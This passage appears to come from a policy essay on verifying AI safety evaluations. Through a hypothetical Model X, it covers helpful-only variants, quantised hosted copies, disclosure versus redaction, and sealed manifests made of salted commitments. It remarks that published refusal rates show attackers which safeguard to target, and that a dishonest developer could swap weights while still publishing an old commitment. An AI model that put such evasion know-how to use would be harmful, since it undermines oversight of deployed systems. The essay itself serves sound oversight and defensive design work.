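The entry for the variant would then read "helpful-only". If the developer had removed the refusals by further training, the launch-day entry could not read "same weights", but that mismatch would be expected and wouldn't suggest that anyone had switched models. To interpret it, the hospital group also needs to know which checkpoint the variant came from and how the developer removed its refusals.

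A score of 41% from such a variant would generally be more reassuring, though helpful-only variants don't always score higher. McCaslin and colleagues note that the version of o1 with safety measures outscored the one without them in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests. They take this as a sign that helpful-only training may damage a model's performance, and recommend testing both versions.

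#### A host serves a quantised copy

A cloud company offers Model X more cheaply by storing each weight in 4 bits. The attestation covers 16-bit weights on the developer's own servers, so a hospital group that buys from the cloud company has no attestation for the system it uses. The International Network's guide warns that different companies may serve "the same underlying model with materially different capabilities" and recommends that evaluators record the provider and any known serving details.

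The guide recommends checking for a badly served copy by comparing early results with scores published by the developer or others. This works for a public benchmark, but only the evaluator has a score for a secret test, so somebody has to ask the evaluator to run it again. The evaluator would then have to send its questions to the cloud company as well as the developer, which gives one more organisation a chance to see them.

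Under the FIPS 140 approach, the cloud company or the developer could declare that the copy is equivalent, and the evaluator would state that it had not tested the copy. The hospital group could then decide whether the lower price was worth the uncertainty.

### Reasons to disclose and reasons to withhold

A developer has understandable objections to publishing the whole statement. The name "mx-rc3" suggests at least two earlier release candidates, and the date shows how quickly the company moves from a checkpoint to a product. Publishing a statement about an unannounced model would reveal that the model exists. Matching weight hashes could also show competitors which products share a model.

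Attackers could also learn from the statement. It shows that with the biology classifiers off, only 3 of the model's 180 answers were refusals. If the model should have refused those questions, an attacker would learn that the classifiers are the main obstacle and could concentrate on them. The 2.1% refusal rate that SecureBio found for the early GPT-6.2 Astra variant was similar information, but the public didn't see it until OpenAI had fixed the problem. Delaying publication may therefore be enough when the developer can fix the weakness.

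These objections apply to some entries much more than others. Test dates, numerical precision, and whether the tested checkpoint is the released one give an attacker almost nothing useful. But an attacker could directly use the text of a system prompt or a classifier's threshold. OpenAI's exception for "any security or confidentiality concerns" covers all of these, so it would let a developer withhold even the harmless facts.

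Others limit what a developer can withhold. SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information for redaction but doesn't let them conceal poor results, and it states whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer omit a sensitive detail if it shows the detail to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that party.

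SB 53 permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A regulator can therefore ask for the full version later. But if the developer kept the only copy, the regulator might have no way to tell whether somebody had edited it.

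ISED suggests deciding what to disclose by audience. The public gets what it needs to understand a result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers get the detail they need to fix problems. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect auditors to publish a summary or redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. For Model X, the division might look like this:

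| Item | Public | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Launch candidate or not; same as the released model or not | Internal name and exact time saved |
| Weights | Salted commitments | Hashes and salts |
| Safeguards | Which kinds were on | Classifier versions and thresholds |
| System prompt | Whether there was one and whether it has changed | Its text |
| Test | Subject, length and version | Questions and correct answers |
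| Result | Score, refusals and threshold | The model's individual answers |

The developer seals its own entries and the evaluator seals the last two, because neither should see all of the other's secrets.

### How a sealed manifest would work

A manifest lists every component of the tested system. The developer can keep the list secret and publish a salted commitment to each entry. With one additional rule about the salts, outsiders can still see which components have changed:

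1. Before the test, the developer writes the manifest and chooses a separate salt for each entry.
2. It publishes the commitments, or gives them to the evaluator if the model is still secret. The evaluator copies them into the attestation.
3. It deposits the manifest and the salts with a third party, such as a government institute.
4. At launch and after every update, it publishes new commitments, using the same salt for the same entry each time.
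5. If a dispute arises, the developer or the third party opens the disputed entry and leaves the others sealed.

The same component with the same salt always gives the same commitment, so readers can see that the component hasn't changed without learning what it is. The salts should still differ between products and between entries. If the system prompt and the classifier's threshold shared a salt, opening the system prompt's commitment would reveal that salt and let an attacker guess the threshold.

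Three months after the launch, the hospital group might see the following, with each commitment cut to its first four characters:

| Entry | At the test | At launch | In June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and tokenizer | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Image encoder | b093 | b093 | 41fa |
| System prompt | e52d | 0a86 | 93c7 |
| Biology classifier | Off | d4b1 | 6e20 |

The result has lapsed because the developer's bug fix in April changed the image encoder. The weights are the same as in March, and the changes to the system prompt and the classifier aren't among the conditions for lapsing. The hospital group doesn't know why the encoder matters, but it can see that the result has lapsed and ask the evaluator to repeat the test.

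If an honest developer used a new salt by mistake, it would cause a false alarm, which it could clear up by opening the entry to the third party. But a dishonest developer could change the weights and keep publishing "7c1e". The commitment would still be valid for the old weights, so the hospital group would see nothing wrong. To detect this, the third party would have to inspect the servers from time to time, or the service would have to run on hardware that signs a hash of the weights it has loaded.

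The developer would also be on record. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a false commitment behind a published safety result could well count as one. The law makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

Evaluators, particularly small ones, could fairly object to the extra paperwork. Reuel and colleagues observe that evaluators haven't widely adopted documentation they have to fill in by hand, and they built their own system to extract most of the information automatically. Software could likewise produce most of the Model X statement. The test program already has its own version number, the settings it requested and the time of each run, and the developer's release system could compute the commitments whenever it deploys a change. People would still have to write the conditions for lapsing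 and decide which entries to seal.
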